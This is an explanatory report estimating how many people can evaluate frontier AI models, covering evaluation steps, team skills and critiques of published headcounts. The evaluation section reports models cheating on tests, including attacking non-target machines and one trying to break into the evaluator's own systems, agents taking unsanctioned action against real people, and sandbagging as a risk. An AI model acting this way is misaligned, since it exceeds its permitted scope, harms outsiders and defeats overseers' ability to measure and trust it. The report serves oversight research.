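# How many people can evaluate frontier AI systems

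## What evaluating a frontier AI system involves and who can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, test them for abilities that could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Some governments and a few independent organisations also run tests. These tests are called evaluations, and the people who design, run or interpret them are called evaluators. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it, and governments use them to judge how worried to be. Nobody keeps an official register of evaluators, so any count is an estimate that depends heavily on how the job is defined.

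### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, has a test called The Last Ones. It is a cyber range, UK AISI's term for a simulated network of computers and services with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. In April 2026 the institute ran it on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic.

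Work on a test like this begins with choosing a threat, long before any model arrives. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes mapping out pathways to harm by identifying the attacker and which ability of the model would help that attacker do damage. If the worry is a beginner, the prompts should read as a beginner would write them. In The Last Ones, the attacker already has a foothold in a company's network and wants to steal data from a protected database. Choosing a threat well requires knowledge of how real attacks unfold and often access to sensitive information about threat actors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for several of the field's tests, told applicants in early 2025 that it preferred tests of the key bottlenecks in an attack, which only a specialist can identify, to tests of general coding skill.

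Someone then has to build the cyber range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the attack has 32 steps in nine milestones and requires the attacker to scout the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI used outside help to build the range, and its thanks appear in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the ranges of the security company SpecterOps.

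Builders also have to write tests that the newest models can't yet pass, which has become hard. Before April 2025 no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, short hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of characters. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, argues that the next tests need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and that such tests cost far more to set up. Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, now has them attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones. Writing a test that a current model still fails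 probably takes someone near the top of the security profession.

Interpreting a score also requires a measure of human performance. For AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute timed human experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks. The evaluation depended on the skilled work of the people who were timed, but a count of evaluators would almost certainly miss them.

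The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, get round its safeguards, or build a "scaffold", which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where the scaffold made a large difference. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaw. Another team put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on ability, and an evaluator who is weak at elicitation gets a reassuringly low score with no easy way of seeing that it is wrong. Elicitation is a machine-learning engineering skill, and it is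 probably the main one that separates an evaluator from a good security tester.

During the test, the model works inside an agent program with a standard hacker's toolkit. It can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and its score depends on the milestones it reaches. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. A newer version of the model later finished in six of ten.

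A model that can attack a network has to be tested in a secure environment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents in a routine cyber test in July took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. Evaluation now includes containment, which requires security engineers who may not work on the results at all.

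After the runs, people read the transcripts to check whether the model did the task or found a way round it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut, with or without intent to deceive. Every model the institute checked attempted this at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked machines that were not the target. In one test that a faulty configuration had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Asking the models afterwards helps little, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute uses a second language model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.

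The opposite problem is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might recognise a hacking test and fail it on purpose. Its score would look the same as if it lacked the ability. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to know the attack well enough to see which step should have been easy, and know models well enough to find the failure odd.

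An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when METR excluded the cheating runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

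METR still had to write a risk judgement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI ability, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. A script can't make that judgement, because it requires someone who knows which evidence to trust when the main measurement has failed. UK AISI needed similar care in judging Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but would not say how the model would fare against a well-defended one, because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

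A biology test goes through much the same steps with different people. Specialists write open-ended questions and marking guides, a language model marks the answers, and human experts check the marks. For more serious concerns, UK AISI also uses "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a harmless stand-in task with AI help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Running these studies is closer to running a clinical trial than to hacking. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* accordingly draws on statistics, psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning.

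### Teams, and the kinds of people in them

Nobody does all of this alone. The Last Ones needed an outside security firm, machine-learning engineers, experts in how attacks work and people to secure the test systems. This makes capacity hard to measure by counting people, since even ten excellent elicitation engineers cannot complete a biology assessment without a biologist.

The most detailed attempt to categorize these people is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also published by LawAI, a legal research institute. It covers "AI security talent", the technical experts a US government would want in an AI-related national security crisis, which is a broader group than evaluators. The main text lists eight categories, and the table in Appendix A adds a ninth, security engineering. Neither shows which categories testing draws on, so the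 last column below matches them against the work that The Last Ones required.

| Category in the typology | Typical skills | Part in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Designing tests, measuring capabilities, spotting deception | Central |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Alignment theory, interpretability, monitoring of a model's reasoning | Substantial: detecting sandbagging and cheating |
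| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection | Substantial: the same knowledge helps break safeguards |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking controls against standards, writing safety cases | Substantial: the risk judgement |
| Security engineering (appendix only) | Access control, storing model weights securely | Supporting: containing the test |
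| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Live monitoring, rollback, shutdown | Supporting: watching runs |
| Adversarial machine-learning defence | Removing back doors, safe fine-tuning | Supporting: further training for elicitation |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated data | Occasional: checking for leaked test questions |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Diagnosing collusion between models | Occasional: tests with several agents |

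The typology does not include virologists or penetration testers. LawAI expects such people to come from elsewhere and work with AI specialists in mixed teams. Its interviewees described people with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field as "exceedingly rare, yet often essential".

People who are expert in both AI and biology are rare, partly because they can't outnumber the experts in the smaller field. Each expertise also takes years to acquire, so few people have had reason to acquire both. Such people are valuable because they can translate between specialists. Suppose a model stalls halfway through The Last Ones. The range may be broken, the scaffold may have lost the model's notes, or the model may lack the skill. A security expert can rule out the first explanation and a machine-learning engineer the second, but they need a common language to establish the third,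 and LawAI warns that specialists usually take far longer to develop one than a crisis lasts.

### Three pools and four numbers

The job has no clear boundary, so it helps to distinguish three pools of people. The narrow pool is people whose current job is evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The wide pool adds people in related work who could do it after a few weeks of preparation. The reachable pool is the part of the wide pool that a given government could put to work within a stated time. Counts also differ in their units. A headcount counts each person once, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, so two people working half time make one FTE.

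In an invented nonprofit with 30 employees, eight people test frontier models full time and four do so half time. Another ten are engineers and researchers on related projects who could switch to testing within a month, and the remaining eight handle finance, recruitment and the office. The narrow pool is 12 people, or 10 FTE, and the wide pool is 22. A journalist counting from the staff page would report 30. If the US government wanted help with classified work within two weeks, and only five of the 22 held a security clearance and could leave their current projects, the reachable pool would be five. A British request might reach a different five people or nobody.

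None of these figures is a mistake, but it is misleading to compare one organisation's 30 with another's 10, or to assume that everyone in a wide pool is reachable.

### Who counts as qualified

AI evaluators need no licence and have no equivalent of the bar examination, and their methods are still settling. In 2024 UK AISI thought the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. Guidance on how to do the work has since begun to appear, though it does not license anyone to do it. One example is *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published for an international network of government testing bodies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still referred to best practice that could later inform formal standards.

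LawAI warns that government hiring managers often cannot tell one highly specialised skill, such as model evaluation, from another. It also mentions unofficial lists of researchers who work on AI risks, and considers any map of the experts outside government a best guess.

Every count therefore relies on a proxy. Job titles are the easiest to collect but among the least informative, since "member of technical staff" can cover nearly anyone at an AI company who writes code. Counting by employer includes the accountants at a testing institute but leaves out the people at SpecterOps who built its ranges. Counting by publications favours academics over staff whose best work is confidential. Peer judgement is probably the best guide to whether someone can elicit a model's abilities or read a transcript well, but peers can vouch only for people they have worked with, so they may miss newcomers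 and specialists inside intelligence agencies.

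## The 2022 and 2025 counts of AI safety staff by organisation

The most cited figures for the size of the AI safety field come from two blog posts by Stephen McAleese, who listed all the organisations he could find and estimated how many people worked at each. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. That definition covers mathematicians and campaigners as well as people who test models, so neither total is a count of evaluators. But the 2025 post gives each technical organisation's size and category, and one category is "Evals", so readers can use it to make a rough estimate of the number of evaluators.

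### How McAleese counted

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) doing AI safety research at each organisation and added them up. He trusted an organisation's own list of researchers most, then what people who worked there told him, then a count of the authors on its publications, and LinkedIn least. The totals were 277 for technical research, which covers machine-learning and theoretical work, and 86 for governance and policy. He rounded these to 300 and 100.

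McAleese changed the numbers considerably in response to readers. He deleted two organisations after a reader said they had no full-time research staff, and cut his count for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, from 10 to 4. Another reader noticed that he was counting some people twice, once under their employer and once as authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in about six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. He put them in a row named "Other", which has 80 people, more than a quarter of the technical total.

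He also gave a 95% confidence interval for each organisation. He added up the lower ends and the upper ends to get his range of 99 to 558 technical researchers, which assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the combined range would be about 170 people wide (the square root of the sum of the squared widths) instead of 459. The errors probably aren't independent, since one person made all the estimates in much the same way. Neither range accounts for organisations missing from his list.

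For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese used web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find more organisations. He also had data from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and publications, and told a reader that the final number was "an intuitive guess" based on these. This time he gave no intervals. He estimated 604 FTEs in active technical organisations and about 500 in non-technical ones, roughly 1,100 in all.

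The post's totals differ slightly between the text and the table. The technical total is 629 FTEs in the text, including 25 at three organisations that have closed, and 645 at the bottom of the table. The table's rows add up to 629. A reader had pointed out that Apart Research, which runs research sprints, was listed twice, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate, so the 645 probably predates the correction. The non-technical total is 500 in the text and 489 in the table. Both gaps are under 3%, which is small compared with the guesswork in the individual entries.

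### The evaluators in the 2025 count

McAleese's "Evals" category consists of the independent evaluators METR (31 FTEs) and Apollo Research (19), and UK AISI (50). Together they have 100 of the 604 active technical FTEs, or 17%. This makes Evals the third-largest category in the table, although the post's text lists the safety of large language models (LLMs) as third.

However, each organisation gets only one category, and plenty of testing happens at organisations in other categories. The table below totals McAleese's active entries by category and lists some organisations that test models or build tools for testing them.

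| Category in the 2025 count | Active FTEs | Organisations that do some testing |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | FAR (15), Google DeepMind (30) |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | 122 | Transluce (15), Anthropic (40) |
| Evals | 100 | UK AISI (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
| LLM safety | 82 | OpenAI (15), Meta (5) |
| AI security | 21 | Palisade Research (6), Gray Swan AI (3) |
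| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| All others | 78 | Epoch AI (5) |

None of the 90 FTEs at the four frontier AI companies are listed under "Evals", so treating that category as the world's supply of evaluators leaves out every evaluator at those companies. Anthropic's whole entry is classed as interpretability, and Gray Swan AI, whose business is attacking models' safeguards, is classed as security.

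A generous count outside the companies would add everyone in AI security, plus FAR, Transluce, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. That gives 166 FTEs, or 27% of the technical total. This is surely too generous for those organisations, since many of their staff do other research, but it shows that the way groups are classified can change the count by two thirds.

Government testers are split across the technical and governance tables. McAleese listed the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, only in the governance table, with 10 FTEs. The same table has 50 at the European AI Office and another 25 at UK AISI. Some of these people presumably run or interpret tests, but the technical table leaves them out.

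The 100 could also be too high for the organisations it does cover. The table doesn't separate people who build and run tests from managers, operations staff or researchers on other projects. UK AISI in particular does research on safeguards and alignment as well as testing.

Both tables omit some evaluators, including RAND, Irregular (which tests models' hacking abilities for AI companies) and SpecterOps (which built cyber ranges for UK AISI). None of the three presents itself mainly as an AI safety organisation. Biologists who write test questions on contract would be missing for the same reason.

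The full 604 doesn't work well as a count of the wide pool either, because it measures a research community that only partly overlaps with that pool. Someone who studies the theory of rational agents would need much longer than a few weeks to become useful in a cyber evaluation, and the table leaves out penetration testers and virologists who might need less time.

### What the growth rate measures

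McAleese fitted curves to his data to estimate how quickly the field was growing. An exponential curve fitted the technical figures best. By that estimate, the number of FTEs grew by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years, and the number of organisations grew by 24% a year.

McAleese had no staff records for the earlier years of the curve, so he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. The table lists Google DeepMind with 30 FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so the model includes 30 DeepMind safety researchers in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organisation at one FTE and add staff steadily, although that would be wrong for organisations that grow fast and then level off.

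In 2022 he assumed steady growth, with each organisation growing in a straight line from zero, which gave a rate of 28% a year. His later assumption puts more people in earlier years, which would lower the calculated rate even if actual growth had not changed. The drop from 28% to 21% therefore doesn't establish that growth slowed.

The rows below show the effect over the three years between the counts. Each starts from a different 2022 figure and ends at 604 in 2025, with all figures taken from McAleese's tables.

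| Starting figure for 2022 | Technical FTEs | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 table projected back to 2022 | 386 | 16% |
| The count made in 2022 | 277 | 30% |
| The count made in 2022 without the "Other" row | 197 | 45% |

The last row is there because the 2025 table has no equivalent of "Other". The 2025 table includes MATS and two researchers who work under their own names, but not the remaining independents. Removing "Other" from the 2022 table makes the lists more alike, though part of the resulting 45% comes from McAleese finding organisations he had previously missed. His totals doubled from 300 to 600, but that is a weak basis for any statement about how quickly people joined.

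The growth curve gives no useful information about growth in the number of evaluators. All three "Evals" organisations date from 2023 in the table, and the model gives each its 2025 size from the start. It therefore shows no evaluators in this category in 2022 and 100 in each year from 2023 to 2025. Projecting a 2026 figure by adding 21% to the 100 would apply a growth rate for theorists and interpretability researchers to evaluators.

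The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese counted 604, and described the error as about 20%. Most of that error comes from the starting point, because the fitted curve passed through only about 200 people in 2022, well below the 277 in his own table. Starting from 277 and growing at 28% a year gives 581 in 2025, within 4% of the later count. This close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the 2025 list covered more kinds of organisation and dropped the independents, so the two figures measure somewhat different things.

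### How many people the count misses

One reader criticised the 2025 count for its inconsistency with the earlier one. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader suggested that with each update McAleese finds people who had already been working in the field for years. If the same is true today, the 2025 figure is also too low. The reader guessed that the true number was 50 to 100% higher, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

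McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, which would raise many of the estimates, and that the new assumption of constant size also raised the figures for earlier years. His 2025 table gives 108 FTEs for 2016, with 104 at organisations already on the 2022 list and four at newly added ones. The jump in the 2016 figure therefore comes almost entirely from the new assumption and is not evidence of a large hidden population.

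The 2022 figures support the reader's estimate better. The 2025 table lists 20 organisations that existed by 2022 but have no row in the technical table McAleese made at the time. They have 143 FTEs in the 2025 table. If the 2022 count had missed all 143, the correct total would have been about 420 instead of 277, or 52% higher. That increase is at the very bottom of the reader's range, and it is the most these organisations could add, because the "Other" row included some of their people, such as MATS participants, and most of the organisations were probably smaller in 2022 than in 2025. These omissions therefore point to a real undercount, but probably one below 50%.

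McAleese's figures for the organisations he did include may also be too low. Insiders and close observers who commented tended to give higher numbers. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, compared with his 30. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, compared with his 10. These corrections are not a random sample, because people are more likely to write in when a number looks too low for their own team. But undercounts are plausible, because a team page can lag behind hiring and a guess based on published papers will miss people who rarely publish.

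The company entries may be the least accurate. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese lists 85 FTEs at the first three and has no entry for xAI, where Olson counted only two or three people. Replacing his 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to 892, an increase of 48%.

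That substitution is probably too simple. McAleese said he counted teams working full-time on technical AI safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from the companies' research agendas. He acknowledged that he might be underestimating them, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time. Mentat complains that Olson's measure has no clear definition. It may include people who enforce usage rules or work on child protection, who are safety staff in the ordinary sense but would not belong in McAleese's table. The companies also hired in the months between the two counts. Even so, a fourfold difference across the same three companies is hard to explain by definitions alone.

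Olson's figure covers only four companies. Nobody appears to have published a new count for the whole field, organisation by organisation, in 2026.

### The estimate of a few thousand

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. The article cites the 2025 total of 1,100 but suggests that it may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* repeats the estimate with the same explanation.

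Neither article explains how 80,000 Hours got from 1,100 to a few thousand. They don't list the additional organisations, give an uncertainty interval, or make clear whether the estimate counts people or full-time equivalents. They also describe the group slightly differently. One says that not everyone in the estimate focuses on the risk of AI systems seeking power, and the other describes people "focused on tackling the most important challenges from AI". A researcher who spends a day a week on AI risk might count only under the first description.

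80,000 Hours was more explicit in the past. In 2022 it used the AI Watch database to estimate about 300 people, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. In January 2023 it raised the estimate to 400, with an interval from 200 to 1,000, and put about three quarters of them in technical research. It also estimated around 800 people in complementary roles, but warned that this figure was highly uncertain.

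Those two numbers add up to 1,200, which is more than McAleese counted two and a half years later. So part of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand may come from including supporting roles rather than from finding more researchers. Growth since 2023 could account for some of the rest. The argument about branding is also good, since McAleese's tables leave out Irregular and RAND.

These figures don't give a number of evaluators. The 100 FTEs under "Evals" are about 9% of McAleese's 1,100, but that share may not hold for the people 80,000 Hours adds, who by definition work outside organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. They could include many security testers or almost none. If the share did hold, a total of, say, 3,000 people would include 270 evaluators. The 80,000 Hours figure of a few thousand is best read as a judgement by people who know the field well that McAleese's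 total is too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

### Estimating the organisations that nobody listed

There is a standard way to estimate how much a list has missed. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of organisations in the same way. If one list has n1 names, another has n2, and m names appear on both, the estimated total is

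N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, one researcher lists 70 organisations that evaluate frontier models and another, working separately, lists 60, with 42 appearing on both lists. The first list contains 42 of the second researcher's 60, or 70%, so it presumably contains about 70% of all such organisations. The estimated total is then 70 × 60 / 42 = 100. The two lists together name 88 different organisations, leaving 12 that neither researcher found.

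The calculation depends on the second list being independent of the first. Suppose the second researcher had copied names from the first list, so that 54 of the 60 matched. The formula would give 70 × 60 / 54, or about 78, although the true number is still 100. If the second researcher had copied all 60 names, the estimate would be 70, and the first list would look complete. Copied names lower the estimate because they add matches without showing how many people the first list missed.

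Differences in how well known organisations are also make the total too low, even when neither list copies from the other. METR will be on nearly every list of evaluators, while a four-person security firm may be on none, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. If one researcher searched only among security firms and the other only among AI safety nonprofits, their lists would have few names in common, and the formula would give a total that is much too high.

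McAleese's two technical tables are a real example of the copying problem. The 2022 table names 21 organisations, excluding "Other". The 2025 table lists 40 that existed in 2022, if research groups are matched to the professors who run them and one Prague group is counted as existing by then because the 2022 table lists it. Twenty organisations appear in both tables. The formula gives an estimated total of 21 × 40 / 20, or 42 organisations, of which the 2025 table would include 95%.

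The 95% figure is unreliable because McAleese wrote the second post as an update of the first, so almost everything on the old list was bound to reappear. The calculation is more useful for judging the 2022 table, which had only half of the estimated 42 even though the copying lowers that estimate. His lists alone are not enough to determine whether the 2025 table has a similar gap.

A better second list would come from somebody who had not seen McAleese's and who looked in different places. For evaluators, good places to start would be the acknowledgements in companies' model reports, government contracts, and the author lists of papers on dangerous capabilities. Most public lists of AI safety organisations are probably not independent enough to help, since their compilers read one another's lists and ask the same well-connected people for advice. McAleese used data from MATS, which was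 sensible for making a fuller list but means a MATS list would be a poor check on it.

Even a good estimate of the number of missing organisations would not establish how many people are missing, because organisations vary in size. The median active entry in the 2025 technical table has 5 FTEs, so 12 missing organisations of that size would add 60 people, while one organisation as large as UK AISI's entry would add 50. Matching lists of named individuals would avoid this problem, but it takes far more work and is complicated by people who have changed jobs between the lists. It also can't account for people who have no chance of appearing on a public list, such as model testers at an intelligence agency.

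## Evaluation staff inside the frontier AI companies

A company's own evaluators usually test a new model before anyone else does, and they see more of it than outside testers. They are hard to count because the companies rarely disclose how many they employ. Outsiders have estimated the number of safety staff in general. McAleese estimated 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Olson estimated 373 people at those three companies and xAI. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team seems to be the only company evaluation team whose size reporters have published.

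### What is known about each company

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in the company's newest models, mainly in biology, hacking and autonomous action. Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that the team had grown to 11 people. It had about 15 by September 2025, according to *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, Fortune, 2025).

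These figures come closest to a count of evaluators alone, though even this team has other work. It has its own blog and ran an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude managed a vending machine business, so its evaluation work may come to somewhat less than 15 FTEs.

Goldman reports that the team runs thousands of tests, well over a hundred for each member. Software must run and mark most of them, so the headcount is a poor guide to how many tests the team can complete, though a better one to how many kinds of threat it can think hard about. Goldman mentions three physicists and one bioengineering expert. If the bioengineering expert is the team's only biologist, losing them would leave a serious gap. Logan Graham, who leads the team, told Goldman that the most desired skill was "craftiness" rather than any particular background.

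In March 2026 Anthropic combined the red team with two other research teams, which study how people use AI and how AI affects the economy, to form an internal think tank called the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* gives the institute a staff of around 30. That figure includes economists and social scientists as well as evaluators, and the red team had not doubled.

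The figure of 15 also leaves out people who test models elsewhere in Anthropic. *Alignment*, the web page of another Anthropic research team, lists "evaluation and oversight" as one area of work, which includes testing whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. The team also trains Claude and shapes its persona. An outsider who doesn't know how the team divides its time can't tell whether Anthropic has 20 evaluators or 100.

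Less is known about the other companies. OpenAI's testing informs its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations. The available headcounts don't separate evaluators from other safety staff at either company. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs at OpenAI, while Mentat, summarising Olson's column, puts the company's safety staff at roughly 200. McAleese's tables list 30 technical and 10 governance FTEs at Google DeepMind. The reader who thought its safety team had more than 40 people didn't say how many of them tested models.

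The table below sets out the published figures and what each one covers.

| Company | Published figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11, then about 15 (Schechner; Goldman) | December 2024, September 2025 | Frontier Red Team, mostly evaluation |
| Anthropic | About 30 (The Decoder) | March 2026 | Red team plus two social and economic research teams |
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs (McAleese) | 2025 | Technical safety research |
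| OpenAI | 15 FTEs (McAleese) | 2025 | Technical safety research |
| OpenAI | About 200 (Mentat) | March 2026 | All full-time safety staff, with no clear definition |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs (McAleese) | 2025 | Technical safety research |
| Meta | 5 FTEs (McAleese) | 2025 | Alignment and safety in its superintelligence group |
| xAI | 2 or 3 (Mentat) | March 2026 | All full-time safety staff |
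| Microsoft | None from McAleese or Olson | | |

A blank for Microsoft doesn't mean it has no evaluators, and the figure of 5 for Meta covers only one group in a very large company.

Job advertisements are a better guide to what evaluators do than to how many there are. Heaton's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* advertises jobs in San Francisco, Seattle and London for research engineers to build and run evaluations, and for research scientists who specialise in autonomy, biosecurity or hacking. But Epoch AI, which has studied the companies' careers pages, warns that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. An advertisement for a research engineer could also lead to one hire, ten or none.

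Estimating team sizes from published work, as McAleese partly did, would probably make Anthropic's red team look too big and teams that publicise their work less look too small. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists 38 posts by the team, compared with 50 for Alignment and 35 for Interpretability. Goldman reports that Anthropic explicitly gives the red team the job of publicising its findings, which is unusual among such teams.

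### How concentrated the field is

McAleese's 2025 table lists 604 active technical FTEs in AI safety, of whom 90 (15%) work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. This suggests that most of the field works outside these companies. By contrast, LawAI's report on surge capacity, meaning the government's ability to bring in outside experts quickly, describes companies like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as employing "hundreds" of researchers on alignment, safety and security.

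To see how much this matters, keep the other 514 FTEs in McAleese's table fixed and change the number at the companies. If C is the number of company staff, their share of the total is

share = C / (C + 514)

The companies employ 37% of the field if they have 300 evaluation staff, and 49% if they have 500. LawAI's "hundreds" fits both numbers, and others well outside that range, so the companies' share could be about a seventh or about half.

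However, the outside number may also grow, because a definition broad enough to count a company's security engineers should also count those at other organisations. The last column below shows the result if the broader definition makes the outside group 50% larger, or 771 people. The 50% is only an illustration.

| Company staff | Where the number comes from | Share with 514 outside | Share with 771 outside |
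|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | McAleese's table | 15% | 10% |
| 300 | A low reading of "hundreds" | 37% | 28% |
| 378 | Olson's 373, plus McAleese's 5 at Meta | 42% | 33% |
| 500 | A higher reading of "hundreds" | 49% | 39% |

The disagreement is probably mostly about whom to count. McAleese counted only full-time technical research teams, while LawAI adds security, which can mean protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Olson's category may be broader still. For example, of four people who help prepare a model for release, one might write a biology test, one might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, one might guard the weights, and one might ban users who try to make weapons. All four could reasonably describe their work as safety, but only the first is clearly an evaluator. McAleese might count the first two, LawAI probably three or four, and Olson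 perhaps all four.

Comparing the counts company by company supports this explanation. If Olson's total of 373 includes about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, about 170 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. McAleese counts 70 at those two, so Olson's figure is about two and a half times as large. At OpenAI it is 13 times as large, and that company accounts for almost two thirds of the gap between the totals. OpenAI runs a very popular chatbot and presumably needs many people to deal with misuse and distressed users, whom McAleese would have left out. McAleese is unlikely to have overlooked 185 alignment researchers at one of the best-known companies in the field, though some of the gap must come from error or from hiring between the two counts.

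None of these shares applies to evaluators. Adding the 15 people on Anthropic's red team to the 100 FTEs in McAleese's "Evals" category would give the companies 13% of a pool of 115. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had 15 each, the companies' share would be 31%. If all three also had 15 people each testing models' behaviour in their alignment teams, it would be 47%. Of these company headcounts, only the one for Anthropic's red team comes from a published report. The range is about as wide as the one for safety staff in general, for much the same reason.

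The companies' total headcounts don't help much either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. Even if its red team had quadrupled since September 2025, it would be only a little over 1% of them. That percentage is relevant to the company's priorities, but it doesn't measure its ability to test a model, which wouldn't change if Anthropic hired another 5,000 salespeople and the percentage roughly halved.

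### The July 2026 letter

A much larger group, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means controlling how fast AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The number of signatories is not a count of the companies' safety experts.

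The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, breaks the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. An employee with no evaluation skills could believe all three, and an excellent evaluator might refuse to sign because they reject the third. The letter also has about three and a half times as many signatures as the 373 full-time safety staff Olson estimates work at four companies. Even if all of them had signed, more than 900 signatures would have come from other employees. The letter is evidence of how widespread concern is inside the companies, but a government couldn't use it as a list of candidates for testing a model.

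### Why companies keep team sizes to themselves

The companies have little to gain from publishing the size of their evaluation teams. A small figure invites criticism, such as Olson's comparison of the companies' safety staffing to a rounding error. A large figure might also be awkward if investors questioned the need for so many staff or a reorganisation later reduced it.

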